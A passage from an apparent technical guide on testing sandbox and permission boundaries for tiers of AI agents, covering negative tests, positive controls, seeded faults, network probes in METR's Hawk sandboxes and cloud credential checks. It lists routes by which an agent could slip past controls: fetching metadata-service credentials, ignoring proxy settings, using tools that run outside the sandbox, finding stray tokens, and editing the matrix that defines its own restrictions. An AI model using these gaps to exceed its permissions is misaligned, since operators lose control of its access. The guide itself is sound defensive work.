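Operations can also be too broad. On a code-hosting service, "write" might include changing a file, deleting a repository and inviting a new member, each with its own permission. An agent that is refused a change to one canary file may still be able to do the other two. Invitations need particular attention because they change the matrix. Lampson's model has explicit rules for who may pass on access, partly so that a program could stop a faulty subordinate from giving it away. If an operator agent can invite a reader to the customer-records account,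 the reader's deny cells may become wrong during a run. Treating "grant access to others" as a fourth operation would add 15 cells to the example.

New services are a common source of gaps. According to OWASP, most authorisation problems arise because developers add or change features in later releases without working out the effect on permissions. It recommends running the tests at every release. In the worked example, each new resource adds nine cells, and the test suite should not run while any of them is blank.

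Denying by default limits the damage from a forgotten service. By default, *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, denies any tool that the policy doesn't mention. A team should still write the denial in the file, because the tests come from it. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* also advises developers to set the rule explicitly, since an update to third-party software can change its default without their noticing.

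The owner of a resource, such as the finance department for the finance network, should also decide whether a cell can change to "allow", rather than the team that wants its agents to work. When a negative test fails, the team can make the test suite pass by closing the hole or by editing the matrix, and editing is faster. OWASP asks developers to be able to justify each permission they grant, and to check periodically that users haven't accumulated more than the design gave them. Recording a reason and a review date beside each allow cell would make both easier. Changes from allow to deny need less scrutiny because they may interrupt work but don't grant access.

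The agents must not be able to edit the file. Builders may write to the staging workspace and operators to both workspaces, so if the company stored its matrix in either one, an agent could change the expected result of a test of its own restrictions. *aiAuthZ* keeps its rules and keys on a separate machine, where the agent has no credentials to read or rewrite them. The matrix and the test code need the same protection.

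## Telling a real denial from a broken test

A broken negative test tends to pass, whereas a broken functional test fails and somebody investigates. Suppose a reader agent tries to open a file in the production workspace and fails. The code-hosting service may have refused the request, but the attempt would also fail if the service were down, the tester had misspelt the file's name, the agent's token had expired or the sandbox lacked the program that sends the request. A test that treats every failure as a denial passes in all five cases, and it can keep passing for months because nobody has a reason to look at it.

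### Why the response alone is weak evidence

OWASP's sample suite partly addresses this problem by accepting only code 403, "forbidden", as a refusal, but services use status codes differently. When a caller without permission requests a private resource, GitHub returns 404, "not found", to avoid confirming that the resource exists. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* lists several other causes of a 404, including an expired token, a stray slash at the end of the address and an unsupported operation. A 403 from GitHub can also mean that the caller has sent too many requests. OWASP's sample would therefore flag a 404 denial as an unexpected result and count a rate-limit 403 as a pass.

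According to AWS's *GetObject*, Amazon's storage service, S3, returns a 404 for a missing file only if the caller has permission to list the contents of the storage area; otherwise it returns a 403. A tester who misspells the name of a canary record could therefore see "access denied" even though the tier can read the real record.

A real refusal can also look like a malformed request. Some Hawk installations block the web search tools that model providers run on their own machines. METR has these installations return code 400, "bad request", with a message that the tool isn't supported. The message doesn't mention the isolation setting because the caller may be the model under evaluation.

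Sometimes the request never leaves the sandbox properly. In most strict Hawk sandboxes that can contact only hosts on an allowlist, programs have to use a proxy. METR warns that programs that ignore the proxy settings, such as ssh, can't reach any of those hosts, and that Alpine Linux's version of the download tool wget can't fetch secure web pages through the proxy. A tester who used that version of wget would find every secure site unreachable, including those on the allowlist.

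Empty results are ambiguous too. Most GitHub requests for a list return only the first 30 items unless the caller asks for more. If a test looks for a canary repository in such a list and the canary is the 31st item, the test will wrongly report that the tier has no access to it.

### Four outcomes

A tester can avoid these mistakes by sorting each probe's result into one of four categories and counting it as a pass only if the intended control refused the request.

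| Outcome | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the intended control | The probe failed, a positive control succeeded and a log shows the refusal | Record a pass |
| Failed for another reason | The evidence points to a different cause, such as an expired token, a rate limit or another control | Fix the probe and repeat it |
| Reached | The probe read or changed the canary record, or got a reply from an address the tier must not contact | Record a boundary failure |
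| Inconclusive | The positive control failed too, or the log has no record of the refusal | Find the missing evidence and repeat the probe |

A test shouldn't pass if a control other than the one being tested stopped the probe, even though the agent didn't get in. The tester should record that something blocked the probe, but that the policy remains untested. Suppose the canary is an encrypted file in S3. For some types of encryption, a caller needs permission to use the decryption key as well as permission to read the file. If the tier can't use the key, the probe fails even when the file's own access policy lets the tier read it. An administrator might later let the tier use that key for an unrelated job, and the file would become readable without any change to its policy.

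The summary should also report inconclusive results separately. If 18 of the 23 deny cells end in a confirmed refusal, four are inconclusive, and in one the agent reaches the service, the company has confirmed 18 restrictions. Reporting 22 would count the four inconclusive results as refusals.

For writes, the tester should check the response and then read the canary using an identity that has permission to do so. GitHub, for example, ends any request that takes longer than ten seconds and returns an error, which doesn't by itself show whether the change went through.

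### The evidence needed for a pass

A probe earns a pass when all of the following are true:

1. The probe fails when the tester sends it from inside the low tier with the tier's own identity.
2. The same probe succeeds at about the same time from an identity that has permission.
3. A log at the control or at the restricted resource records the refusal.

The positive control in step 2 shows that the service was running, the name was right and the canary was available. S3, for example, returns an error for a file in archive storage until somebody restores it, even to callers with full permission. Running the control just before and after the probe makes it harder to mistake a short outage for a refusal.

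But the permitted identity has its own token and usually its own sandbox, so its success doesn't show that the reader's token was valid or that the reader's sandbox had a working program. The tester can check both by using the same program and token to send a request that the reader is allowed to make. In the worked example, staging and production share a hostname, so the reader can read a staging file just before it tries production. If the staging read succeeds, the reader's production read fails, and the operator's production read succeeds, then an outage, an expired token, a missing program and a misspelt name are unlikely explanations for the failure.

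The operator's token should stay out of the reader's sandbox. Sending both requests from there would be simpler, but a reader agent might find the token later, as PocketOS's agent found one. If the comparison has to run on the same kind of machine, the tester should use a disposable copy of the sandbox and destroy it afterwards.

The log in step 3 helps identify which control refused the probe. If the network is supposed to stop it, the record has to come from the firewall or proxy. An empty log at the target proves little, because a probe that never left the sandbox leaves no trace there either. Each probe should also carry a unique marker that the tester can search for. All of a Hawk installation's sandboxes share one public address, so the address alone doesn't show an outside service which sandbox sent the probe.

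AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied (403 Forbidden) errors in Amazon S3* explains that S3's denial messages include the type of policy responsible and whether that policy forbade the action or just didn't allow it. The same details go to CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity. The tester can compare the policy type with the control the test was meant to check.

If the caller and the storage area belong to different organisations, the caller gets only a generic "Access Denied" message. If several types of policy refuse a request, the message mentions only one of them, so the policy being tested may also have refused the request even when the message mentions a different one. To find out, the tester has to change the other policy in a test copy so that it allows the request, then try again.

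The record may also be missing because nobody turned on logging for that type of event. CloudTrail logs management events by default but not data events or network activity events, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. Reading, writing and deleting a file in S3 are data events, according to AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?*, so a company with default settings would have no CloudTrail record of a refused attempt to read an S3 file.

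Even a working log can have gaps. METR describes the log of Hawk's proxy as "best effort". The log includes refused requests only up to a set limit and can lose entries, even though the proxy still enforces its rules. If an entry is missing, the tester should mark the probe inconclusive and repeat it.

### Positive controls for the 23 deny cells

In the worked example, a higher tier can supply the positive control for 11 of the 23 deny cells. The other 12 cover writing to the package mirror and any use of the finance network. No tier has permission to do either, so those cells need a separate control identity.

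| Resource | Deny cells | Who can run the positive control | Different requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | 3 | A separate identity that may publish packages | 1 |
| Staging workspace | 1 | Builder or operator | 1 |
| Production workspace | 4 | Operator | 2 |
| Customer-records account | 6 | Operator | 3 |
| Finance network | 9 | A separate identity owned by the finance department | 3 |

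That makes ten different requests, because several tiers can share one control. For example, an operator's successful read of a production canary is the control for both the reader's and the builder's probes. Six of the ten are already in the suite as functional tests of the operator tier. The company has to add only four, but it must run all ten close in time to the probes they support.

The finance network needs controls even though no agent should have access to it. If the test file contained the wrong finance hostname, all nine tests would pass without reaching the finance network. The control identity should have access only to a canary record, and its credential should stay out of every agent's sandbox.

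*KEP-1611* proposed a similar approach for the network tests of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers. The existing suite had 25 tests and took between 30 minutes and an hour. The proposal called for a truth table of the connections between all pods, the small groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together. Such a table lists the connections that should work as well as those that shouldn't, so it includes many of the positive controls.

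### An open baseline in AgentBay

In *AgentBay*, Piao, Min and colleagues (2025) describe a positive control for an Alibaba Cloud sandbox service. They ran two attacks on an ordinary Linux machine and repeated them in an AgentBay session, which has its own virtual machine and default-deny network rules. In one attack, an agent tried to delete the whole file system and read secrets from the host. In the other, it visited a web page with a script that collected local tokens and sent them to an outside server.

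Both attacks worked on the ordinary machine. In AgentBay, the deletion damaged only the session's own files, no host secrets leaked, and the network rules blocked the connection to the outside server. Without the test on the ordinary machine, a reader might have wondered whether the attacks worked.

The two environments differed in many ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the network rules from that of the virtual machine or a missing program. Piao and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each attack, and they didn't test whether a session's credentials could reach a restricted cloud account. Their introduction labels the evaluation "with hypothetical data", so it is safer to treat the comparison as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the product.

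A closer comparison would be to run the script twice in copies of the same sandbox, changing only the outbound network rule. If the script connects with the rule open and fails with it closed, the rule very likely stopped it.

### Seeded faults and the detection rate

Opening that rule in a test copy is an example of a seeded fault. It works as a positive control for one probe. With many such faults, added one at a time, the tester can also measure how good the whole suite is at finding holes:

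detection rate = faults found / faults seeded

If a tester seeds 20 faults and the suite finds 17, the detection rate is 85%. The more closely the seeded faults resemble real ones, the better that rate indicates how far to trust a pass on the real system.

Software engineers call this mutation testing. Martin and Xie's *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (2007) applied it to policies written in XACML, a standard language for access rules. Their tool made copies of a policy, each with one change, such as turning a "deny" rule into a "permit" rule or removing the condition that limited a rule. They then sent a set of requests to the original and to each copy. If any request got a different result from a copy than from the original, the set had found that copy's fault.

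They compared three ways of choosing requests on 11 policies.

| How they chose the requests | Average number of requests | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 47% |
| A subset of the random requests that exercised the same parts of the policy | 3.6 | 38% |
| By reversing a rule and finding a request whose answer changed | 5.6 | 59% |

Fewer than six targeted requests found more faults on average than 50 random ones. The difference was largest for a conference-management policy with 82 seeded faults. The targeted requests found 79 of these faults, while the random requests found none because none matched any of the policy's 15 rules.

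Tests can also exercise a rule without revealing its faults. On one real policy from a document repository, the random requests exercised 92% of the rules but found only 31 of 157 faults. A test suite for agent tiers could likewise exercise every firewall rule and still miss most possible faults.

Some seeded faults do not change any access decision, so no test can detect them. The three test sets detected fewer than 11% of the faults that changed how rules or policies combine, and Martin and Xie suspected that many of those faults were harmless. Before counting an undetected fault as a miss, the tester should confirm by hand that it allows access that the original policy denied.

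That check can reveal a fault that another control hides. If the tester makes the customer-records account in the test copy accept the builder's token, the builder's probes still fail at the network, so the suite will find the fault only if it includes the probe that skips the network block.

Martin and Xie used the original policy as the standard, so their method would miss a mistake already in that policy. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) notes that tests of this kind need human experts to judge whether each response is right. In the worked example, the resource owners made those judgements when they filled in the matrix.

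The most useful faults to seed in a tier are those that open access. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes suitable changes, including turning a prohibition into a permission and replacing the role in a rule with another. If the tester changes "operator" to "builder" in the rule for production, the builder's read and write probes should get through and the operator's functional tests should fail. Other changes alter the default decision, which applies when no rule matches a request.

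The person who writes the tests shouldn't be the only one who chooses the faults. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used seeded faults to evaluate a program that checks access policies language models have extracted from documents. At first, the checker missed all 60 unwanted permissions added to two of the four policies, because its tests came from sentences in the documents and no sentence mentioned those permissions. After the researchers required every permission to have a source sentence, the checker found all 60. A tier's test suite would also miss extra permissions if somebody wrote it only from the list of what the tier may do.

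With that repair, the checker found 915 of 918 faults. But Habib and colleagues had designed those faults around the checker's rules, so they added four more kinds based on mistakes the language models had made. One kind widened a permission from a single field of a patient's record to the whole record. The checker found only 11 of those 120 faults, because the wider permission looked valid. For agent tiers, the equivalent would be giving builders access to the company's whole code-hosting account when they need only the staging workspace.

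The checker found 91% of faults across all 12 kinds, but 38% (69 of 183) of the plausible-looking faults that widened access. A tester should therefore report separate detection rates for faults that widen access and faults that only block legitimate work.

The checker missed three of the 918 seeded faults for a different reason. Each fault altered a permission that the checker had already flagged as wrong, so the results stayed the same. The checker caught all three once the researchers corrected the original error. A tier test that already fails can hide a second hole in the same way, so the tester should close known holes before seeding new ones.

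### False alarms

A probe can also appear to succeed when the tier has no access. METR documents two cases where an ordinary measurement makes a sandbox look more open than it is.

In some Hawk sandboxes, outgoing connections go to a proxy that accepts each one before contacting the destination. If the destination refuses or doesn't answer, the proxy then resets the connection. A port scan, which checks which of a machine's numbered entry points accept connections, will therefore find every port open. Looking up a hostname doesn't show whether the host exists, because the sandbox can get a stand-in address either way.

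The same proxy can make open ports look closed. It tracks at most 8,192 destinations and drops each one about five seconds after the last new connection to it. A scan that covers more ports than this will find some of them refused, even if they would normally accept a connection.

A tester can detect the first problem by including a made-up host in the scan. If the made-up host also seems to accept connections, the scan can't distinguish open from closed. The "connect" cells in the worked example require a response from the resource, so a connection that opens and then resets doesn't count as reached. The contents of a canary record or a reply that only the real service could give would be better evidence.

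METR's other case involves gVisor, a layer that handles a sandboxed program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) so that they don't go straight to the host machine's kernel. Inside gVisor, a program can create a user namespace, a separate set of user accounts and privileges that ordinary containers on Hawk don't allow. It can also write to a special file that would normally pass commands to the kernel, and the sandbox reports no filter on system calls. A security scanner that compared these readings with an ordinary container's would rate gVisor as weaker.

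The readings describe gVisor's imitation of the operating system. Commands written to the special file never reach the host, and the new namespace exists only inside gVisor. The filter is missing from the sandbox because gVisor runs behind one on the host. METR advises testers to judge whether the host was reached. A tester can do that by placing a canary on the host and checking from outside the sandbox whether the probe changed it.

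## Testing what a tier can reach over the network

Suppose a reader agent tries to load a page from the finance network. Its sandbox has to look up the hostname, find a route, open a connection, set up encryption and send the request. A different control can stop the attempt at each step, so a network probe should record how far the attempt got as well as whether it failed.

### The steps of a connection

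The sandbox first asks a name server for the hostname's numeric address. If the lookup fails, the tier might still be able to connect to the address directly. Lookups also need their own test, because a name server that forwards them to the internet can let small amounts of data leave an otherwise sealed sandbox. On AWS, a machine's usual firewall rules, called its security group, don't filter lookups through Amazon's name server, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*. A company can filter them with a separate firewall for lookups.

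Next, the operating system needs a route, a path over which it can send data to the address, and some sandboxes have none. One Docker setting removes a container's network interface, and a strict Hawk sandbox that runs in a Nitro virtual machine and uses no network normally has no network card. A probe there fails before it reaches any firewall, so the tester won't find a log entry and should record the sandbox's list of network interfaces instead. The tester should still try a request through the proxy, because according to METR, some Hawk installations carry traffic for sandboxes without a card through the host machine.

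If there is a route, the probe can try to connect to one of the service's ports. Firewalls, security groups and Kubernetes network policies usually filter traffic at this step, by address and port. Some firewalls reject a connection immediately, while others silently drop it, so the probe times out. A machine with nothing listening on that port also rejects connections, so a rejection alone doesn't show that a firewall blocked the probe. If a proxy accepts every connection first, a successful connection doesn't show that the probe reached the service, which is why port scans of some Hawk sandboxes are misleading.

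For a secure website, the two sides then set up encryption. The opening message normally includes the hostname in readable form, so a firewall can compare it with an allowlist. Permitted and forbidden services can share an address, so a probe may connect and still fail at this step. But a certificate error may only mean the test is broken. A proxy that reads encrypted traffic presents its own certificate, and a program that doesn't trust it stops before sending a request. METR warns that browsers can't load secure sites through Hawk's proxy because they keep their own list of trusted certificates.

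Finally, the probe sends its request. A proxy that can read the request can apply rules to its path and method, such as GET for fetching data or POST for sending it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy that checks each request against an ordered list of rules for host, path and method, and denies anything that no rule allows. When it denies a request, it returns code 403 with the reason, which the tester can compare with the rule under test. The proxy also has an audit mode that logs what it would deny without blocking anything, so a log entry is evidence of a refusal only if the probe also failed.

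The same proxy can apply a looser policy while a sandbox is being set up, then switch to the agent's own policy before the agent runs its first command. When it switches, it closes every connection opened during setup. A tester can check this by opening a connection during setup and trying to use it after the switch.

In some configurations in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the harness checks the agent's request before any of these steps and may refuse to run it. Such a refusal doesn't test the sandbox's network rules. To test those rules, the tester needs a script that is already running inside the sandbox.

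### Where to run the probe

The script has to run under the same user account as the agent's commands, because some firewall rules apply to only one account. For example, AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* gives a Linux rule that blocks only a web server's account from one address. With a rule like this, a script run as an administrator would connect and raise a false alarm. It would be worse if the rule named the wrong account and the tester used that account too, because the test would pass even though the agent could still connect.

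AWS also notes that these Linux rules disappear by default when the machine restarts, and that a rule for a group covers only users who have that group as their primary one. Either problem could leave an agent unrestricted even though the rule looked correct when the administrator wrote it. The tester should repeat the probe after a restart.

At least one probe should run from a child process, which is a program started by another program. Agents routinely use child processes, for example when a shell command starts an installer that starts a downloader. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tied their firewall rule to the agent's user account so that it also covered child processes.

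Some of an agent's tools may run outside the restricted processes. GitHub warns that the firewall for its Copilot agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. It doesn't cover setup steps or servers that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol. The firewall could therefore block a probe run from the shell even if one of those servers had full internet access.

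Hickey (2026) describes probes that missed this kind of gap in *SaltBench*, a benchmark for coding agents. A run could start only after five probes had passed, including one that tried to read forbidden files. That probe ran from the shell and from a program the shell started, both inside the sandbox. The harness's own file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, so the restriction did not apply to it. In 278 transcripts from one part of the project, no agent had tried to read a forbidden file with that tool. The network restriction had a similar gap. In five runs with Google's Gemini models, the agent's client returned web search results, and Hickey removed those runs from the comparisons.

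A tester therefore needs to list the agent's tools and find out where each one runs. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect, the evaluation framework Hawk uses, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. A probe sent through the same channel runs in the same place as the agent's own commands, but any tool that runs elsewhere needs a separate probe.

The suite also needs a program that ignores proxy settings. Many programs read these settings from an environment variable, which other programs can ignore. The tester should send one probe through the proxy to test its rules, and another directly to test whether the firewall blocks traffic that bypasses the proxy. If the direct probe connects, any agent can avoid the allowlist by using a program that ignores the proxy settings.

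For the direct probe's positive control, the tester can run the same program in a disposable copy of the sandbox with the firewall open.

### Which destinations to test

Testing only the restricted service's hostname leaves several other ways to reach it, and it gives no information about the rest of the network. A fuller suite covers these destinations:

| Destination | What a successful probe shows |
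|---|---|
| The restricted service, by name | The lookup, firewall and proxy all let the tier through |
| The same service, by numeric address | The controls block the name but not the machine |
| An IPv6 address | The rules may cover only IPv4, the older address system |
| Private address ranges | The tier can reach machines on the company's internal network |
| The cloud provider's metadata address | The tier may be able to get the host machine's credentials |
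| Another agent's sandbox | One agent may be able to interfere with another |
| An unrelated public host | The sandbox may have open internet access |

Cloud services often change their IP addresses, so the tester should look up the current ones from outside the sandbox before each run. A probe to an address the service no longer uses would fail whether or not the sandbox blocks the service.

IPv6 needs a direct probe. Hawk's proxy looks up only IPv4 addresses and returns code 503 for a host that has only an IPv6 address. The 503 is caused by this limit of the proxy, so it doesn't show that the sandbox's firewall blocks IPv6.

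Scanning every address in a private range is slow and may disturb other systems, so the company can instead place a canary server in each range that the tier must not reach. A permitted hostname could also point to a private address, by mistake or on purpose. Hawk's proxy checks the address behind each hostname and refuses to connect if it is private. A tester can test this with a hostname that the company controls.

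The metadata address deserves its own probe because reaching it can give an agent access to the cloud account. Software on a cloud machine uses this address to get information about the machine. On AWS it is 169.254.169.254, or fd00:ec2::254 if the company has turned on IPv6 for it. Companies often give a machine a role, which is a set of permissions its software can use. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, a program on the machine can fetch temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service. If a reader's sandbox can reach the address, the reader may be able to act with the host machine's permissions.

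Security groups don't filter traffic to the metadata address, according to AWS. A company could remove every outbound rule from a machine's security group and still leave the machine's credentials within an agent's reach. On AWS's Elastic Container Service, a company can block the address in two of the networking modes, but not in host mode, where containers share the host machine's network, AWS says.

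*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes tests of several of these destinations on a live system. Sandman is Amazon's sandbox service for training AI agents, and it created 3.1 million sandboxes for coding agents in two weeks. The team found that sandboxes without its outbound firewall rules could get tokens from the metadata service, but chose not to try fetching the credentials. Other testers should stop at the same point, because a reply from the metadata service already shows that the restriction has failed, and a real credential could end up in the test's logs.

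In another check, an unrelated program on the same cluster ran commands inside sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked, because those sandboxes accepted incoming commands without a credential. Testing only what a sandbox can reach would have missed this, so the suite also needs to test whether other workloads can reach the sandbox. Sandman now requires a separate token for each sandbox and limits which machines can connect to each one.

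The simplest probe, an attempt to reach the public internet, revealed a third problem. Six sandboxes labeled as denying outbound traffic could reach the internet because an unpatched version of Sandman's software had created them, and only a patched version installed the firewall rules. The other 2,540 sandboxes with that label had the rules. A random sample of ten from all 2,546 would have included an open sandbox only about 2% of the time, so checking each new sandbox is safer. Sandman now probes outbound access from inside every grading sandbox before using it.

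### Hawk's network rules

With no network settings, a Hawk sandbox on Kubernetes can reach only the cluster's name server and the other services in its own sample (one attempt at one task). A strict evaluation can also list permitted hosts. Each rule below can be tested with two probes, one that should work and one that should fail.

| Rule | Should work | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| The allowlist uses exact hostnames | A listed host | An unlisted subdomain of that host |
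| Listed hosts accept only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests | Downloading a file | Sending data with POST |
| Git access is read-only on three large code-hosting sites | Copying a repository (clone) | Uploading a change (push) |
| Each sample is separate | Another service in the same sample | A sandbox in a different sample |

The last rule assumes that the task allows its own services to talk to each other.

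Hawk's allowlist matches exact hostnames, which can surprise people. METR gives the example of hf.co, an address for Hugging Face. Listing it doesn't permit the separate hosts that serve the files, so downloads fail until someone lists those too. In GitHub's firewall, allowing a domain also allows all its subdomains. A company that copies an allowlist from Hawk to GitHub would therefore open more hosts than before, which it could detect by probing an unlisted subdomain.

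The method rule makes uploads harder, but it doesn't make a permitted host safe. METR points out that a read request can carry information out in its address or headers, and that the host may do more than return a file. The rule also depends on Hawk's proxy, so if the operator has turned the proxy off, a listed host accepts every kind of request. A tester can check which case applies by sending a harmless POST request to a listed test server that the company owns.

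On Kubernetes, Hawk always blocks the metadata address, a second AWS address that supplies credentials to pods, and the installation's main internal network, whatever the task's settings allow. These blocks are most worth testing in a sandbox with full internet access, where a failed probe can't be due to a general lack of connectivity.

Hawk separates samples by restricting the connections each sample can start. METR warns that the shared area where the sandboxes run isn't itself a boundary, so other programs on the cluster may not face the same restriction. A probe between two samples doesn't test those programs.

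None of these results apply to Hawk's other sandbox providers. Docker applies its own network rules, and sandboxes on Amazon's virtual machines or on the hosting service Modal have whatever protection the provider and operator have set up. The task determines which provider Hawk uses, so the tester should record the provider beside every result and repeat the suite for each provider.

### Reachability tables for Kubernetes

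Kubernetes uses network policies to control which pods can connect to each other. A separate network plugin has to enforce these policies. Some plugins, such as Flannel, don't support them, so a correct policy may have no effect.

Kubernetes' *Defining Network Policy Conformance for Container Network Interface (CNI) providers* (2021) describes a tool that implements the earlier truth-table proposal by comparing a table of expected connections with one of observed connections. The tool creates nine pods, three in each of three namespaces (separate areas of a cluster). Every pod then tries to reach every pod, including itself, for a total of 81 attempts. The first round runs without any policies, and all 81 attempts should succeed, which provides a positive control for the whole table. The tool then adds, changes or deletes a policy, repeats the attempts and compares the results with the expected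 table. According to the Kubernetes design proposal, only four of the 25 tests in the older suite checked any connections before applying a policy.

One published example used a policy that should have left all 81 connections open, but all 27 connections from one namespace failed. The pattern helped developers find a bug in the OVN Kubernetes plugin, which could keep blocking traffic even after every policy was deleted. In a test of agent tiers, this kind of bug would make negative tests pass because the bug blocked the traffic, rather than the tier's policy.

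*Cyclonus* (2021), a tool that extends this approach, generates policies automatically and tests them one at a time. An example run covers 112 cases. Kubernetes reported that the tool had found issues in almost every plugin tested, although all the issues in two of the plugins had already been fixed. Cyclonus can also calculate the expected table from a set of policies without a cluster.

The calculated table will repeat any mistake in the policies, so a company testing its tiers needs a third table, taken from its access matrix. If that table differs from the calculated one, somebody wrote the wrong policy. If the calculated table differs from the observed one, the plugin isn't enforcing the policy correctly or the probe is broken.

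The Cyclonus examples wait 15 seconds after each policy change before probing, so that the plugin has time to apply it. The Kubernetes proposal left out tests of whether existing pods obey new policies and whether new pods obey existing ones. Agent sandboxes start and stop constantly, so a tester should probe one that was running before a policy change and one that started afterwards.

A large cluster may be harder to describe in a single table. Koç, Martin Navarro and Aura (2026), in *Network Policy Verification in Kubernetes*, say that organisations still struggle to work out which pods can reach each other when they use several plugins and overlapping policies. Tables of pods also leave out services outside the cluster, which the tester can add as extra columns. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends policies that match those services by hostname, because their numeric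 addresses change.

### Results for the finance and customer-records rows

In the 45-cell example, the finance network and the customer-records account have 15 deny cells between them. Five of these are connect cells, three for finance (one per tier) and two for customer records (reader and builder). Suppose the company's sandboxes send web traffic through a proxy with an allowlist, and a firewall is supposed to block any traffic that bypasses the proxy.

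Each connect cell needs one probe by name through the proxy and one direct probe to each type of address the service has. The finance server has only an IPv4 address, while the customer-records database has both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, so the five cells need 12 probes. In these invented results, every positive control succeeded.

| Tier and resource | By name, through the proxy | Direct, IPv4 | Direct, IPv6 | Result for the cell |
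|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, finance | 403, in proxy log | Rejected, in firewall log | No address | Pass |
| Builder, finance | 403, in proxy log | Rejected, in firewall log | No address | Pass |
| Operator, finance | 403, in proxy log | Login page loaded | No address | Boundary failure |
| Reader, customer records | 403, in proxy log | Rejected, in firewall log | Rejected, in firewall log | Pass |
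| Builder, customer records | 403, in proxy log | Timed out, no log entry | Rejected, in firewall log | Inconclusive |

Ten of the 12 probes ended in a confirmed refusal. A cell passes only if all its probes end that way, so the company has confirmed three of the five restrictions.

The operator's result comes from a firewall rule. Operators use a database program that ignores proxy settings, so an administrator opened the firewall to the private address range that contains both the customer-records database and the finance server. A test that used only the proxy would have recorded a pass. The administrator should narrow the rule to the database's own addresses. The tester should then repeat the finance probes and check that operators can still use the database.

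The builder's timeout needs more investigation. An operator reached the same database address just before and after the probe, so the database was running. But a fault in the builder's sandbox could have stopped the attempt, and the firewall has no record of it. The tester should confirm that the program works in a disposable builder sandbox with the firewall open, then repeat the original probe.

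The other ten deny cells in these rows cover reading and writing. Two have become urgent because the finance server's own login is now the only known control between operators and the finance records. The tester should try to read and change a finance canary with the operator's credentials before anyone closes the firewall, because the probe won't be able to reach that login afterward.

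## Testing what a tier can do in a cloud account

In the worked example, staging and production share a hostname, so a connection test can't show whether readers are blocked from production. A tester has to try the reader's credentials on the account itself.

### Why a hostname doesn't settle access

Some services put the workspace's name in the address of every request, so a proxy can tell workspaces apart. METR's example Hawk rule lets a sandbox copy repositories from a single GitHub organisation by listing paths that begin with the organisation's name. Other services use the same address for every customer. The sample request in Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* goes to an address that doesn't identify an organisation, and the API key determines whose account it uses.

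A rule that restricts paths can also leave a gap. Hawk's proxy can add a credential to the requests that a rule allows, so the sandbox never holds it. The proxy replaces any credential that the sandbox put in the standard header, but a key in another header or in the address still reaches the service. METR notes that the rule restricts the paths but not the account. An agent that finds a key to somebody else's account may therefore be able to use that account through an address the company approved.

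Blocking one hostname may not cut off an account either, because a service can have several. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's September 2026 table of services that can restrict access by workspace. For Claude, the table lists claude.ai, claude.com, anthropic.com and api.anthropic.com, along with their subdomains.

A test of the account has five steps:

1. List every credential the tier can read.
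2. Ask each provider which identity and scopes the credential carries.
3. Try to read a canary record in the restricted workspace.
4. Try a harmless write to the same record.
5. Check the provider's audit log for both attempts.

The tester repeats steps 2 to 5 for every credential on the list.

### Listing the credentials

The inventory has to include credentials that nobody meant the agent to have, like the token in the PocketOS case. The tester should search a running sandbox, using the same user account as the agent, in these places:

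- Environment variables, which often hold keys that the harness passed in at the start.
- Files, including configuration files, shell history, scripts and the older versions stored in a code repository.
- Browser sessions, since a saved cookie can give access without a password.
- Cloud metadata, which can supply the credentials of the host machine's role.

A second search after the agent has done some typical work may find more credentials, because installers and login commands often save them to disk. The inventory should record each credential's location, type and fingerprint (a short code computed from the secret), but not the secret itself, because anyone who could read the inventory could then use it.

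If the tier isn't supposed to reach the metadata service, the tester should stop at the service's first reply, as in the network tests, and have an administrator look up the role's permissions. If the tier is allowed to use the role, the tester should add the role's credentials to the list with the others.

The search will miss credentials that a proxy adds outside the sandbox, although the agent can use them. On Hawk, the evaluation's settings list these credentials next to the rules that use them. METR warns that if a permitted path repeats the request's headers in its reply, the agent will receive the credential. Hawk's path rules are also case-sensitive, so a rule for "open" won't cover "OPEN". A tester can check both behaviors with a dummy credential and a test server that the company owns.

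Supabase, a company that hosts databases, gives each project a role called service_role that bypasses all the rules about which rows a caller may see. Supabase's *Row Level Security* tells developers to keep the key for this role on the server. If the key is in an agent's sandbox, testing the row rules with an ordinary key will understate what the agent can read.

### Checking identity and scopes

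Many providers will identify the owner of a credential. On AWS, the GetCallerIdentity request returns the account and the role or user. GitHub's replies can include a header that lists a token's scopes, even when the request fails. In *404s for any authed request on REST API*, a 2021 post on GitHub's community forum, a user described requesting a private repository and getting a 404. The headers showed that the request needed the "repo" scope and the token had both "repo" and "delete_repo".

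So the right scope didn't guarantee access to that repository. A scope describes kinds of operation, and the service may separately limit where the caller can perform them. The headers also showed that the token could delete any repository its owner had enough access to delete. If a reader's token had the delete scope, the tester should report it even if every production probe failed.

For its newer fine-grained tokens, GitHub can return a header that lists the permissions a request needs. The tester has to compare this list with the token's settings.

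Decoding a token in the common JWT format shows the user and the scopes. *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026), from the identity-software company Okta, describes decoding tokens in a test of an agent that answers questions about pay. The payroll tool had separate scopes for reading one's own salary, reading everyone's and changing anyone's. Charlie, an engineer, could read only his own salary.

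Okta first registered the agent as an ordinary service application, and the agent received all three scopes when it requested them on Charlie's behalf. Okta then gave the agent its own identity and had the authorisation server check Charlie's permissions as well, and the server refused the same request.

The token with too many scopes still correctly named Charlie as the user, so a tester who checked only the identity might have missed the fault. A test that used only the chief financial officer's account would also have missed it. He had all three permissions, so both designs granted everything when Okta repeated the requests for him.

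Okta sells the design that did better in its test, and a company could configure a service application more strictly than Okta did. The tokens Okta published as evidence show which permissions the agent obtained. A tester would still have to try those permissions on the service.

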